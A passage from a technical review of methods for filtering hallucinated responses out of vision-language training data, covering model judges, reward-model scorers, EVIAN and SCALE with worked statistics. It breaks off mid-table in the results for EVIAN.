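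The image can also mislead a judge. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) manipulated images and asked models to score how well each image matched a text. Every judge they tested gave inflated scores to manipulated images, and changing the prompt did not remove the problem. The result shows that a judge's score can depend on image features unrelated to accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how often MAmmoTH-VL's judge went wrong, because ordinary training images contain no such deliberate manipulations.

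MAmmoTH-VL's own quality scores may hint at self-preference. InternVL2-Llama3-76B also rated samples of the data before and after rewriting, and it gave the rewritten version a higher average relevance score, 4.4 out of 5 against 4.2. But relevance fell in all six caption datasets, where Llama wrote the new responses. The simpler explanation is that Llama had no access to the images, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations with these figures. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that the rewritten data was better, because they come from the model that wrote most of it.

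### What sixty items can show

To test the filter, Guo and colleagues had three people and the model each label the same 60 items "good" or "bad". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rates an item "good". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

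The average kappa between the three people was 0.55. When Guo and colleagues replaced each person in turn with the model, the average rose to 0.64. That average still includes agreement between the two remaining people. The model's kappas with the three people were 0.73, 0.70 and 0.63, an average of 0.69. The human average was low mainly because one person often disagreed with the other two.

Guo and colleagues describe 0.60 to 0.80 as good consistency, citing a paper by McHugh. But McHugh labels 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate", according to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a medical study.

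The sample size is a bigger problem than the label. Suppose two raters each call 70% of items good. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreeing on 49 of the 60 items would give a kappa of 0.56, and agreeing on 51 would give 0.64. The model's apparent advantage over a human rater could therefore be a difference of about two items. For one such pair of raters, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.86.

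Kappa also treats both kinds of error alike, so it doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. If the 60 items resembled the rewritten data as a whole, the judge would have rejected about 22 of them, and only about five would have been images of text. These numbers are too small to estimate how often the judge wrongly rejected an item, especially for a single type of image.

### What the judge rejected

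Rejection rates differed widely between types of data. In the table, "OCR" (optical character recognition) means questions that depend on reading text in an image. The last two columns are calculated from the counts Guo and colleagues report.

| Data type | Pairs before | Pairs after | Rejected | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 1,104,960 | 498,337 | 54.9% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
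| Charts | 7,326,189 | 3,782,029 | 48.4% | 59.5% | 48.7% |
| General questions | 1,726,180 | 1,584,308 | 8.2% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Captions | 244,874 | 199,853 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Mathematics | 590,894 | 518,393 | 12.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Other | 1,315,039 | 1,178,275 | 10.4% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

The filter kept 7.8 million of 12.3 million pairs, or 63.1%. It kept only 51.6% of chart pairs, so charts fell from 59.5% of the data to 48.7% (59.5% × 51.6% ÷ 63.1%). Charts and OCR together fell from 68.5% of the data to 55.2% and accounted for 91% of all deletions.

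A developer can rebalance the types after filtering, and Guo and colleagues seem to have done so. Charts make up 15.4% of the final 12 million pairs, or about 1.8 million, fewer than the 3.8 million chart pairs that passed the filter. But rebalancing can't undo losses within a type. If the judge tends to reject pairs about crowded charts, the remaining chart data will be simpler no matter how much of it the developer uses.

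Guo and colleagues take the high rejection rates as a sign that current models hallucinate more about charts and text. That may be right, but a judge that reads charts badly would also reject many of them. The rejection rate depends on three unknowns:

rejected = (share wrong × share of wrong pairs caught) + (share correct × false rejection rate)

Very different values can produce the 48.4% for charts, as in these two invented cases:

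| | Wrong at the start | Wrong pairs caught | Correct pairs rejected | Total rejected | Correct pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor writer, good judge | 50% | 90% | 6.8% | 48.4% | 250,000 |
| Better writer, poor judge | 20% | 70% | 43% | 48.4% | 2.5 million |

Someone would have to check a sample of both kept and rejected charts by hand to tell the two explanations apart. Both may be true when the same model writes and judges the responses, because a model that reads charts poorly would write false responses and also judge them unreliably.

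Response length may also contribute. As with long descriptions, one error is enough for a whole-pair filter to reject an answer, and the NATO answer uses eight values that the writer could misread.

Rejection rates also vary with the model. Guo and colleagues compared InternVL2-Llama3-76B with two much smaller models, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For mathematics, the rejection rate was 12% with the large model and about 43% with either small one. The difference was smaller for OCR, where the rate was 55% with the large model and between 59% and 60% with the small ones.

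*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that judges can be too strict with small print. It turned written questions into images to test whether models understand text in that form, and used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct to check that each image matched the original text. On 200 samples with human labels, the judge was right 75% of the time, and most of its errors came from being too strict. Small type and dense layouts seem to have caused some of them. In one image with 9-point type, the judge wrongly reported that the words "the" and "fluffy" were missing from an answer option.

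This judge is newer than MAmmoTH-VL's and had the correct text in front of it, which should have made the task easier. But it was tested on typed questions rather than charts, and 75% accuracy across three quality grades can't be converted into a false rejection rate. Liu, Feng and colleagues had people review every image that received less than the top score, which isn't practical for the 4.5 million pairs that MAmmoTH-VL's filter deleted. If MAmmoTH-VL's judge has the same weakness, the filter removed correct responses about the images that are hardest to read. Losing breadth can hurt performance. Removing low-scored data from FineVision, a later dataset, made models worse.

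Docmatix, Hugging Face's large 2024 dataset of questions about documents, had a much lower rejection rate than MAmmoTH-VL's 55% for OCR. A text-only model wrote its questions and answers from the transcribed text of PDF files, and the developers discarded about 15% of the pairs as hallucinations. They found these with simple rules, such as searching for computer code and for the word "unanswerable", and did not check the answers against the page images. An answer that gives the wrong total from an invoice would pass these rules, so the lower rejection rate doesn't mean that Docmatix had fewer errors.

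### The effect on a small student

Guo and colleagues tested the filter by training two small student models in the same way, both built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and comparing them on 15 benchmarks. They trained one on one million pairs drawn at random from the rewritten data before filtering, and the other on one million pairs drawn after filtering. The table also includes a student trained on the original short answers, from a separate experiment. Guo and colleagues don't give that experiment's sample size, but the experiment's scores for filtered data are almost identical to those here, so the set-up was probably the same.

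| Benchmark | Original answers | Rewritten, unfiltered | Rewritten, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 56.5 | 26.8 | 63.0 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 47.3 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 76.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| MMStar (general) | 43.3 | 14.0 | 44.6 |
| MMBench (general) | 67.8 | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 56.1 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 19.8 | 19.3 | 22.6 |
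| MMMU-Pro, vision (university subjects) | 13.0 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 48.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

Filtering the rewritten data raised the average by 7.3 points and improved every score except MMMU-Pro. Without filtering, rewriting the answers to add reasoning lowered the average by 5.7 points compared with the original answers. After the judge removed the worst rewrites, the average was only 1.6 points higher than with the original answers, and scores on documents and everyday scenes were no better.

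ChartQA rose by 36.2 points and MMStar by 30.6, together accounting for over 60% of the total gain from filtering. The other 13 benchmarks rose by an average of 3.2 points. MMStar is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25%, so the student's score of 14.0 before filtering suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Some of the MMStar gain may therefore come from better formatting, and the same could be true of ChartQA, where the expected answers are short.

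None of the 15 benchmarks measures hallucination directly. Guo and colleagues didn't report CHAIR, POPE, or any test of what a student model invents in a long description. The higher ChartQA score is consistent with fewer misread values, but a student could answer short chart questions better and still add false details when describing a photograph.

Both students were trained on the same number of pairs, so the gain can't come from extra data. But filtering shrinks the full dataset from 12.3 million pairs to 7.8 million, and this comparison doesn't measure the effect of that loss. In a separate experiment with a larger student, Guo and colleagues found that most scores kept improving as they added data, up to 12 million pairs.

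Filtering changed the mix of data. A random sample of one million pairs would contain about 595,000 chart pairs before filtering and 487,000 after. The filtered student did better on charts despite training on fewer chart examples, which is good evidence that the remaining chart data was more useful. It was also trained on about 204,000 general questions instead of 140,000, which may explain some of its improvement on MMBench and RealWorldQA. A third student, trained on unfiltered pairs in the same proportions as the filtered set, would have shown how much of the gain came from removing bad responses.

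## Qwen2.5-VL: trained scorers that grade answers on several qualities

A scorer that grades several qualities separately shows where an answer falls short, which MAmmoTH-VL's single verdict does not. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (February 2025) describes how the Qwen Team at Alibaba used such scorers to prepare the instruction data for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The resulting SFT data has about two million entries, half of them text only.

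### Sorting the pairs before grading them

In the first stage, a classifier called Qwen2-VL-Instag sorts the pairs into eight domains and 30 subcategories. The coding domain, for example, splits into debugging, generation, translation and understanding.

In the second stage, rules remove answers that are repetitive, cut off, badly formatted, off topic or potentially harmful. Reward models then grade the remaining question-answer pairs. A reward model gives an answer a numerical quality score and is usually trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The Qwen Team's reward models grade questions for complexity and relevance, and answers for correctness, completeness, clarity, relevance and helpfulness. For tasks that depend on the image, the grading emphasizes whether the answer interprets the image accurately and uses it.

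A single correctness grade covers both hallucinations and factual errors, so a low grade doesn't distinguish between them. The preference for complex questions may also raise the share of wrong answers that the scorer has to catch, because models answer hard questions less reliably.

Sorting the pairs first lets a developer set a different threshold for each domain. The Qwen Team describes its filtering as tailored to each domain but gives no thresholds. An invented example shows why a single threshold would work badly. Suppose correct answers about printed text average 6 out of 10, because an answer like "Platform 4" scores low on completeness, and wrong ones average 4. Suppose also that true photo descriptions average 9 and false ones 7.5. A threshold of 7 would delete most of the correct text answers and keep most of the false descriptions. Thresholds of 5 for text and 8 for descriptions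 would work better in both domains.

This takes more work because someone has to check a sample by hand to set each threshold. At 200 pairs per subcategory, that would be 6,000 pairs in total.

### How to train a scorer

Grading millions of pairs with a large model is expensive, so developers often have a strong model label a small sample, train a smaller model to predict those labels, and use the smaller model to score the full dataset. Most of the published examples below filter image-caption pairs for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to connect images with text. They show how to build a scorer, but they are only indirect evidence about filtering instruction-response pairs.

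Wang, Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuned Multimodal Language Models Are High-Quality Image-Text Data Filters*, built an early one called MLM-Filter. It can grade a caption from 0 to 100 on four qualities:

- Image-text matching: whether the caption captures the main objects and theme of the image.
- Object detail: whether it describes properties such as number, colour and position in line with the image.
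- Text quality: grammar, vocabulary and fluency.
- Semantic understanding: whether it adds information that the image alone doesn't show, such as a person's profession or the name of a building.

GPT-4V, or GPT-4 working from a written description of the image, supplied the labels. Wang, Mrini and colleagues picked 1,000 examples for each quality, spread evenly over the scale so that the scorer wouldn't just learn the most common grades. They trained LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model, on these examples mixed with 46,000 ordinary instruction examples. The scorer writes the grade before its explanation, so a developer can stop it after the grade. At the reported speed, it would grade a million captions in about ten hours on one graphics processor.

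For each grade, they then kept the top 30% of 128 million web captions and trained CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, on that selection. The table shows the results with GPT-4V's labels. CLIPScore, the usual method at the time, ranks captions by their similarity to the image, as measured by CLIP.

| Selection method | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 25.8 |
| CLIPScore | 32.8 |
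| Image-text matching | 34.2 |
| Object detail | 33.7 |
| Text quality | 30.9 |
| Semantic understanding | 24.0 |
| Matching and detail both above threshold | 34.5 |
| Matching or detail above threshold | 33.9 |

Selecting for semantic understanding did worse than no filtering, although it did slightly better with GPT-4's labels (27.0). Wang, Mrini and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which mostly involve image classification and make little use of such information. But claims that nobody can check from the image can also raise the grade, so an invented profession could score as high as a real one.

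*Trust the Model* (Toibazar, Al-Badawi et al., 2025) used a much smaller scorer, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL-2B. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 5,000 captions from 1 to 10 and explained each grade, and people reviewed the labels. The small model then learned to reproduce them. On a sample of 4,994 web captions, it gave 19% a score of 9 or 10 and 65% a score of 7 or 8. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 would therefore raise the share of captions kept from 19% to 84%, which gives a developer little control over how much data to keep.

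With a threshold of 9, the filter kept 3,500 of 20,000 captions. Toibazar and colleagues trained one captioning model on these and another on all 20,000. Gemini preferred the first model's caption for 59.4% of 500 test images. It compared the captions with a reference, but it had also written the labels for the scorer, so the result may partly measure how well the student learned Gemini's preferences.

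When a small scorer is trained on a strong model's grades, the strong model's mistakes become training labels. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by having Claude 3 Sonnet write captions of a specified quality for real images. Captions unrelated to the image are labeled 0, those with obvious errors 1, those with a single wrong property 2, and detailed, accurate ones 3. The resulting scorer, UniFilter, uses a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and processes 130 image-caption pairs per second. It identified the intended level for 94.8% of the validation examples. Claude also wrote nearly all of those, so the figure doesn't show how well UniFilter would catch other models' errors.

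On this scale, a caption that calls the black SUV red but gets everything else right should score 2 out of 3. That is a reasonable grade for overall quality, but the threshold has to be above 2 to filter out the caption.

Multimodal models pre-trained on UniFilter's selection averaged 31.3 on five tests with questions about images, compared with 30.4 for text quality, the best of MLM-Filter's four grades. Text quality had done worse than CLIPScore when the model being trained was CLIP, so the most useful grade seems to depend on the model being trained and the test.

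A scorer can also learn from comparisons. Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, used them to build ScoreRS, a scorer for satellite and aerial images. They replaced the part of Qwen2-VL-7B that predicts words with a layer that outputs one number, s. The difference between two scores gives the probability that text A is better than text B:

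p(A better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If text A scores 2 points higher than text B, the model assigns an 88% probability to A being better. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the better text in each labelled pair. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change them. No particular score means "true", so a developer has to choose the threshold by checking samples or by keeping the highest-scoring texts up to a fixed share of the data.

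For captions, GPT-4o compared three texts per image, and people agreed with its choices in 926 of 1,000 cases. For questions with fixed answers, Muhtar and colleagues used a simpler method, labelling the dataset's answer as better whenever Qwen2-VL-7B gave a different one. If the dataset's answer was wrong, the scorer was trained to rate the wrong answer higher. This may not be rare, given how many wrong dataset answers Qi and Wang found.

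### How a good average can hide a false answer

The Qwen Team doesn't explain how it combines its five grades for an answer, though the method can determine whether a false answer stays in the training data. For ScoreRS, GPT-4o chose the best caption by averaging grades for accuracy, completeness, conciseness, objectivity and spatial clarity, so accuracy counted for a fifth of the result. EVIAN also averages its separate scores.

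Suppose the question is what vehicle the people in the car park are loading. One response describes the scene at length but calls the black SUV red. Another is just "A black SUV." A third is detailed and entirely true, but it gets a lower grade because it mentions a fire extinguisher that the scorer fails to detect in the image. The grades, out of 10, are invented.

| Response | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Relevance | Helpfulness | Average | Minimum |
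|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but false | 2 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.8 | 2 |
| Short and true | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Detailed and true, but misjudged | 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.4 | 4 |

With a threshold of 7 on the average, the filter keeps the false response and deletes the short true one. An answer graded 0 for correctness would still average 8 if it had full marks for everything else. Adding more qualities makes this worse because correctness then counts for less.

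Filtering on the lowest grade instead, with a threshold of 5, removes the false response but also both true ones. This rule is sensitive to scorer mistakes. If each of the five grades had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly low, the filter would reject about 23% of good answers (1 − 0.95⁵).

A third option is a veto on correctness. The filter could require at least 7 for correctness and an average of at least 5 for the other four grades. It would then keep the short answer and remove the false one, but it would also remove the misjudged answer, because a veto relies on a single grade. A veto is still the most sensible of the three rules for reducing hallucinations, since completeness and clarity can't make up for a false statement, but it requires a scorer that grades correctness accurately.

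MLM-Filter provides some evidence on how to combine grades. Keeping only captions that passed on both matching and detail did slightly better than keeping those that passed on at least one. But with the same thresholds, the stricter rule would also have kept fewer captions.

Separate grades from one model may not be independent either. Zou and colleagues found a bias toward informative answers. A scorer with that bias could give a detailed but false response a high grade for correctness, and no way of combining the grades would then reveal the error.

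### How far scorers disagree

A developer could use several scorers to reduce the effect of one scorer's mistakes. *Mixture-of-Scores* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compared 18 scorers on CC3M, a collection of web captions. The scorers were versions of CLIP, BLIP and related models that measure how similar an image and a text are. When each scorer ranked the captions, the standard deviation of a caption's rank across scorers ranged from 4 to 46 percentage points. For many captions, removal would therefore depend on which scorer the developer chose.

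Wu and colleagues also report almost no overlap between the sets that different scorers would remove, even if each removed half of the data. This probably overstates the disagreement. If the overlap includes only captions that all 18 scorers would remove, a caption is left out even if only one scorer would keep it.

The scorers agreed most on very good and very bad captions, and least on captions that were of middling quality or described rare objects or crowded scenes. A caption with one false detail among several true ones is likely to be of middling quality, so these scorers may be least reliable on the kind of error a hallucination filter needs to catch.

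Plain averaging did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues instead gave more weight to scores that were close to the others:

wₖ = exp(dₖ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(dⱼ/τ)

Here wₖ is the weight of scorer k, and dₖ is the negative of the average distance between scorer k's score and the other scores. τ is larger when the scorers disagree more, and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. With scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20 and τ = 1, the weighted score is 0.62, compared with a plain average of 0.58.

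They used each method to filter the captions and trained CLIP on the results. On one test of finding the right caption for an image, accuracy was 24.3% with the weighted score, 22.7% with the plain average and 23.5% with the best single scorer. The weighting assumes that the majority is usually right. If most of the scorers miss the same errors, as HalluciDoctor's three related judges may, the weighting reduces the influence of the scorer that detects them.

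Large multimodal models used as judges also disagree. *Learning What Matters* (2026) used three of them, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B, to check reward-model training data in which each example has a preferred and a rejected answer. The models first chose the three most relevant of 21 dimensions for each question, then compared the two answers on the dimensions they agreed on. Only 77.6% of 414,200 examples passed the consistency check.

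### How much to keep

Muhtar and colleagues tested ScoreRS by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on different shares of a remote-sensing dataset, first on captions and then on instruction data. Higher numbers in the table are better. LHRS-Bench is a harder test of general knowledge about remote-sensing images.

| Captions kept | Instruction data kept | Classification | Question answering | Locating objects | LHRS-Bench |
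|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 79.2 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 65.2 |
| 30% | 100% | 80.1 | 77.2 | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 30% | 77.6 | 78.3 | 54.2 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 60% | 83.2 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |

The best combination tested kept 30% of the captions and 60% of the instruction data. Gemini Flash generated the captions, while most of the instruction data came from established test collections. The instruction data may therefore have contained fewer errors, so a strict filter would mainly have removed useful examples.

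ScoreRS accounts for only part of the gains. When Muhtar and colleagues kept the same shares of the data using a CLIP-based score, the model reached 82.0 on question answering, nearly as high as with ScoreRS, but only 79.5 on classification. They didn't train on a random selection of the same size, so part of the improvement in question answering could come from using less data or a different mix of tasks.

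*HalDec-Bench* includes such a control, though for captions. It used Qwen3-VL to score five million machine-written captions, then trained CLIP on about a million of the highest-scoring ones. This selection beat a random one by 1.3 to 2.4 points on three of four image-caption matching measures and lost by 0.6 points on the fourth.

Muhtar and colleagues did not use a dedicated hallucination test, but their question-answering tests include questions about whether something is present in an image, much as POPE does. With the best combination, accuracy on these questions barely changed for high-resolution images (68.7 to 68.9) and rose from 67.4 to 86.6 for low-resolution ones. The CLIP-based selection reached 92.7 on the low-resolution questions, so a scorer that grades overall quality better doesn't necessarily do more to prevent false claims about what is in an image.

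### What developers disclose

The Qwen Team does not report the retention rate or false rejection rate of its filter for Qwen2.5-VL, or the accuracy of the reward models. It also reports no ablation comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, so the filter's effect on hallucination is unknown.

Published test results don't isolate the filter's effect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 55.2 on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusion, while its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 58.1. The Qwen Team had also changed the vision encoder and more than tripled the pre-training data, so the drop doesn't show that the filter failed. Muhtar and colleagues also list Qwen2-VL among the models whose developers had already used scorers to filter data.

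The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes a very similar filter for about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only. Qwen2.5-VL first removes questions whose answers would be hard to verify, and the Qwen Team rewords ambiguous ones. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-VL then grade the answers. Removing hard-to-verify questions should make answers easier to score, but it may reduce coverage of open-ended tasks. Qwen2.5-VL's weaknesses in perception could also carry over to Qwen3-VL.

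The description of the filter again includes no retention rate or ablation. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 63.2 on HallusionBench, 8 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The score fell in one release and rose in the next although the filtering method changed little, so other changes probably had a large effect on it.

The Qwen Team acknowledges that SFT left Qwen3-VL with some false assumptions. The team used a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make the model "unlearn strong but flawed knowledge priors ingrained during SFT". The tasks included counting objects in images that defy expectations and reading complex clock faces. Filtering out false responses would not necessarily have prevented these errors. If nearly every dog in the training data has four legs, a model can learn to answer "four" without counting, even though each response is true.

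*Xuanwu* (2026), which presents a content moderation model, reports using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B to cross-check answers and selecting a core set of about 70,000 of 840,000 samples, or roughly 8%. Its developers selected for overall quality, so this percentage doesn't show how many answers were false. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes filtering by several criteria and then refining the SFT data for quality and difficulty.

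*Gestalt* (2026) has the most specific check for hallucination among these recent models. The model compresses each image into a limited set of visual tokens, which can erase small details. Its developers used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct to verify that the evidence for each response was still available after compression. A response can be true of the original image and still fail this check, because a model trained on responses whose evidence it can't see would learn to guess.

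## EVIAN: separate scores for visual accuracy, facts and logic

*Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares training on filtered data with training on unfiltered data, which the Qwen reports don't do. Its filter, EVIAN, separates each response into visual descriptions, inferences and factual claims about the world, then scores each part. HalluciDoctor also splits responses, but only into objects, attributes and relations.

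### Splitting a response by type of statement

A large text-only model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, splits the response in three steps. Suppose a response about the car park photograph reads: "People are packing luggage into a red SUV, so they are probably leaving on a trip. SUV is short for 'standard urban van'."

1. **Tagging.** The model copies the response word for word and marks the inferences and knowledge claims. Here it would mark the trip as an inference and the meaning of "SUV" as knowledge. Everything unmarked counts as visual description.
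2. **Distillation.** The model rewrites each marked passage as a neutral description of something visible, or deletes it. Here it would delete both.
3. **Synthesis.** The model turns what is left into a fluent visual summary: "People are packing luggage into a red SUV."

EVIAN uses the tagged response and the summary only for scoring. If the pair passes the filter, the student model trains on the original response, including any false parts.

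The splitting model never receives the image, so it has to sort statements by their wording. In one example from its prompt, "This is a 1976 postage stamp from Hungary, a country in Central Europe", only the last phrase gets a knowledge tag. The date and the country of origin stay in the visual part, even though the print on the stamp may be too small to confirm either.

Distillation can also introduce new errors. In one of the paper's examples, "this is likely a wedding dress" becomes "a white dress", but the model has no image to get the colour from. If the dress were red, the response would lose points for a colour it didn't contain. The prompts forbid new information, yet in another of their examples "light" coming through a window becomes "bright light". Jia and colleagues acknowledge that splitting errors can affect the scores, but they don't measure how often this happens.

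### How the scores work

A compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct then gives three scores from 1 to 5, each with a short explanation:

- **Logical coherence (S_L):** whether the inferences follow from the image. An undeniable conclusion gets 5, a plausible but unprovable one gets 3, and pure speculation gets 1.
- **Factual accuracy (S_K):** whether the knowledge claims agree with what the model knows. Fully correct claims get 5, and a major error, such as calling Paris the capital of England, limits the score to 2.
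- **Image-text consistency (S_V):** whether the image supports the visual summary. A fully supported summary gets 5 even if it leaves things out, and a clear contradiction should bring the score down to 2 or below.

The overall score is the mean:

S = (S_L + S_K + S_V) ÷ 3

EVIAN ranks all pairs by this score, and a developer keeps as many as needed from the top.

A response with no inferences gets a default score of 2 for logic, and one with no knowledge claims gets 2 for facts. These defaults are meant to favour informative responses, but they have odd effects. The table applies the rules to some invented responses about the car park.

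| Response | Logic | Facts | Image | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description, all true | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Plain description that calls the black SUV red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| True description with a well-supported inference | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| True description with a largely wrong fact | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Red SUV, but a perfect inference and a correct fact | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |

The last response contradicts the image but still scores a full point higher than the faithful description. EVIAN makes the usual problem with averaging worse by marking down a faithful description for leaving out claims it had no reason to make.

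The scoring prompt is also more lenient than the rule in the main text. Under the prompt, a score of 2 is only for descriptions where just one or two minor details match the image, and a description can score 3 even if some statements are "potentially incorrect". A long description with one wrong colour could therefore get 3 for consistency, which would raise the mean in the last row to 4.3.

These rules penalise false facts only lightly. A largely wrong claim gets 2, the same score as no claim. Adding a fact to a plain description can therefore raise its factual score by three points but lower it by only one. Adding an inference can change the logic score by the same amounts, so the ranking favours responses that explain and interpret.

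The scoring penalizes short answers most. A correct answer of "64" to a question about a chart would normally get 3.0 at best, because it contains no inference or outside fact. The data that Jia and colleagues filtered includes collections of questions about charts, documents and infographics, and a strict cutoff could remove most of them. They don't report which types of data remained. None of their six benchmarks is dedicated to charts or documents, so their results would probably not reveal such a loss.

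### What a 7B model can check from memory

EVIAN's factual score depends on the knowledge stored in a model with 7 billion parameters, which has no search engine or reference work to consult. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the uncompressed version of the same model on 500 factual questions written by people, such as which city the Rococo style originated in. When the questions were in text form and needed no image, the model answered 48.6% correctly and 50.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 0.6%. GPT-4o answered 77.6% correctly.

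Many of these questions cover obscure facts, so the model is probably much better at checking common claims in training data. But its low refusal rate means it is likely to guess about unfamiliar claims, and EVIAN's scale has no option for "don't know". EVIAN could therefore give a false date for a little-known brand a 5, or a correct one a 1.

The splitting model has more than 30 times as many parameters and probably knows more facts. It could check claims that don't depend on the image, such as what "SUV" stands for, but EVIAN doesn't use it for this.

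### SCALE, the predecessor

The main alternative to EVIAN is SCALE, an earlier filter from an overlapping team (Xu, Estornell and colleagues, 2025, *Better Reasoning with Less Data*). SCALE compares the response with captions of the image instead of the image itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a general caption and one suited to the task, such as a description of where objects are for a question about location. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then makes the comparison and grades the response's clarity, its relevance and the rarity of the task.

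Two other scores cover the image (blur and noise) and the text (informativeness, complexity and completeness). SCALE combines them as follows and keeps the top 10%:

S = 0.2 × image quality + 0.2 × text quality + 0.6 × multimodal quality

This lets a strong text model judge the responses, but the captions are its only information about the image. If they leave out the small fire extinguisher in the car park, a true mention of it looks unsupported. If a caption gets the SUV's colour wrong, the judge may penalise a correct response.

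Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on roughly 50,000 pairs that SCALE selected from 500,000. The model then averaged 84.23 over eight benchmarks, compared with 83.94 when trained on the full data, 82.65 when trained on a random selection and 83.48 before fine-tuning. On questions in the CRPE test about whether objects exist, accuracy was 97.1% before fine-tuning and 97.2% after. Accuracy had so little room to improve that this result is almost no evidence of whether SCALE reduces hallucination.

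Filtering by similarity can reduce accuracy. In the same test, when Xu and colleagues selected the pairs whose text and image CLIP rated most similar, accuracy on the object questions fell to 89.6%.

### A test set with planted errors

Real datasets don't come with labels for their errors, so Jia and colleagues added errors themselves. For clean data, they used 50,000 pairs that SCALE had selected from its pool of 500,000. They drew another 250,000 pairs at random from the same pool and had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct rewrite each response to include an error.

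The model first checks whether a response contains outside knowledge or reasoning. If it contains knowledge, it has an 80% chance of getting a factual error, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in London. Otherwise, if it contains reasoning, it has a 60% chance of getting a logical error, such as predicting that a child stacking blocks will become a great architect. All remaining responses get a visual error, which may be a wrong attribute, position or action, or an invented or misidentified object.

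EVIAN's scores separated the clean and corrupted pairs with an AUC of 0.86. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen clean pair scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

This doesn't show how clean the top of the ranking is, and corrupted pairs outnumber clean ones five to one. If a cut let through 15% of the clean pairs and 1% of the corrupted ones, it would keep 7,500 clean and 2,500 corrupted pairs, so a quarter of the selected data would still contain planted errors. Jia and colleagues don't report the actual share of corrupted pairs in the selected data.

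The EVIAN paper reports that 92.3% of clean pairs scored at least 3.0 and that the scores of corrupted pairs peaked around 3.0. It argues that this peak shows EVIAN detects subtle flaws. The scoring rules suggest another reading, because a plain description with a planted visual error also gets 3.0 if the judge misses the error entirely. An otherwise plain and accurate description gets the same score if the judge catches a major factual error, so a 3.0 doesn't show whether the filter noticed anything wrong.

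The AUC may also overstate how well EVIAN detects errors. SCALE had selected the clean pairs partly for being informative and complete, while the corrupted pairs came from a random sample, so the clean pairs might have scored higher even without the corruption. Scoring the same responses before and after corruption would have avoided this.

The same model planted the errors and split the responses, which may have made the splitting easier. For one kind of logical error, the model's instructions required words like "so" or "therefore", which also help a tagger find inferences. The planted errors fall into three groups that match EVIAN's three scores, but natural mistakes may be harder to sort, especially if a model misread a chart or confused two similar objects. Jia and colleagues also don't describe a step like DetailVerifyBench's for removing errors that a language model could find without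 the image.

### Results on POPE

To test the filter's effect on training, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on the 10,000 pairs that EVIAN ranked highest, or 3.3% of the total. This selection left out at least 40,000 of the 50,000 clean pairs. They trained other models in the same way on 10,000 pairs chosen by other methods, and one on all 300,000.

CLIPScore, ALBEF, BLIP and BLIP-2 rank pairs by the overall similarity of image and text. In another comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave each pair a single quality score. The average in the table covers POPE and five tests of general ability.

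| Training data | POPE | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 pairs | 78.17 | 63.77 |
| Random 10,000 | 75.50 | 63.18 |
| CLIPScore | 74.57 | 65.28 |
| SCALE | 73.81 | 67.41 |
| BLIP | 73.40 | 65.74 |
| ALBEF | 72.29 | 64.69 |
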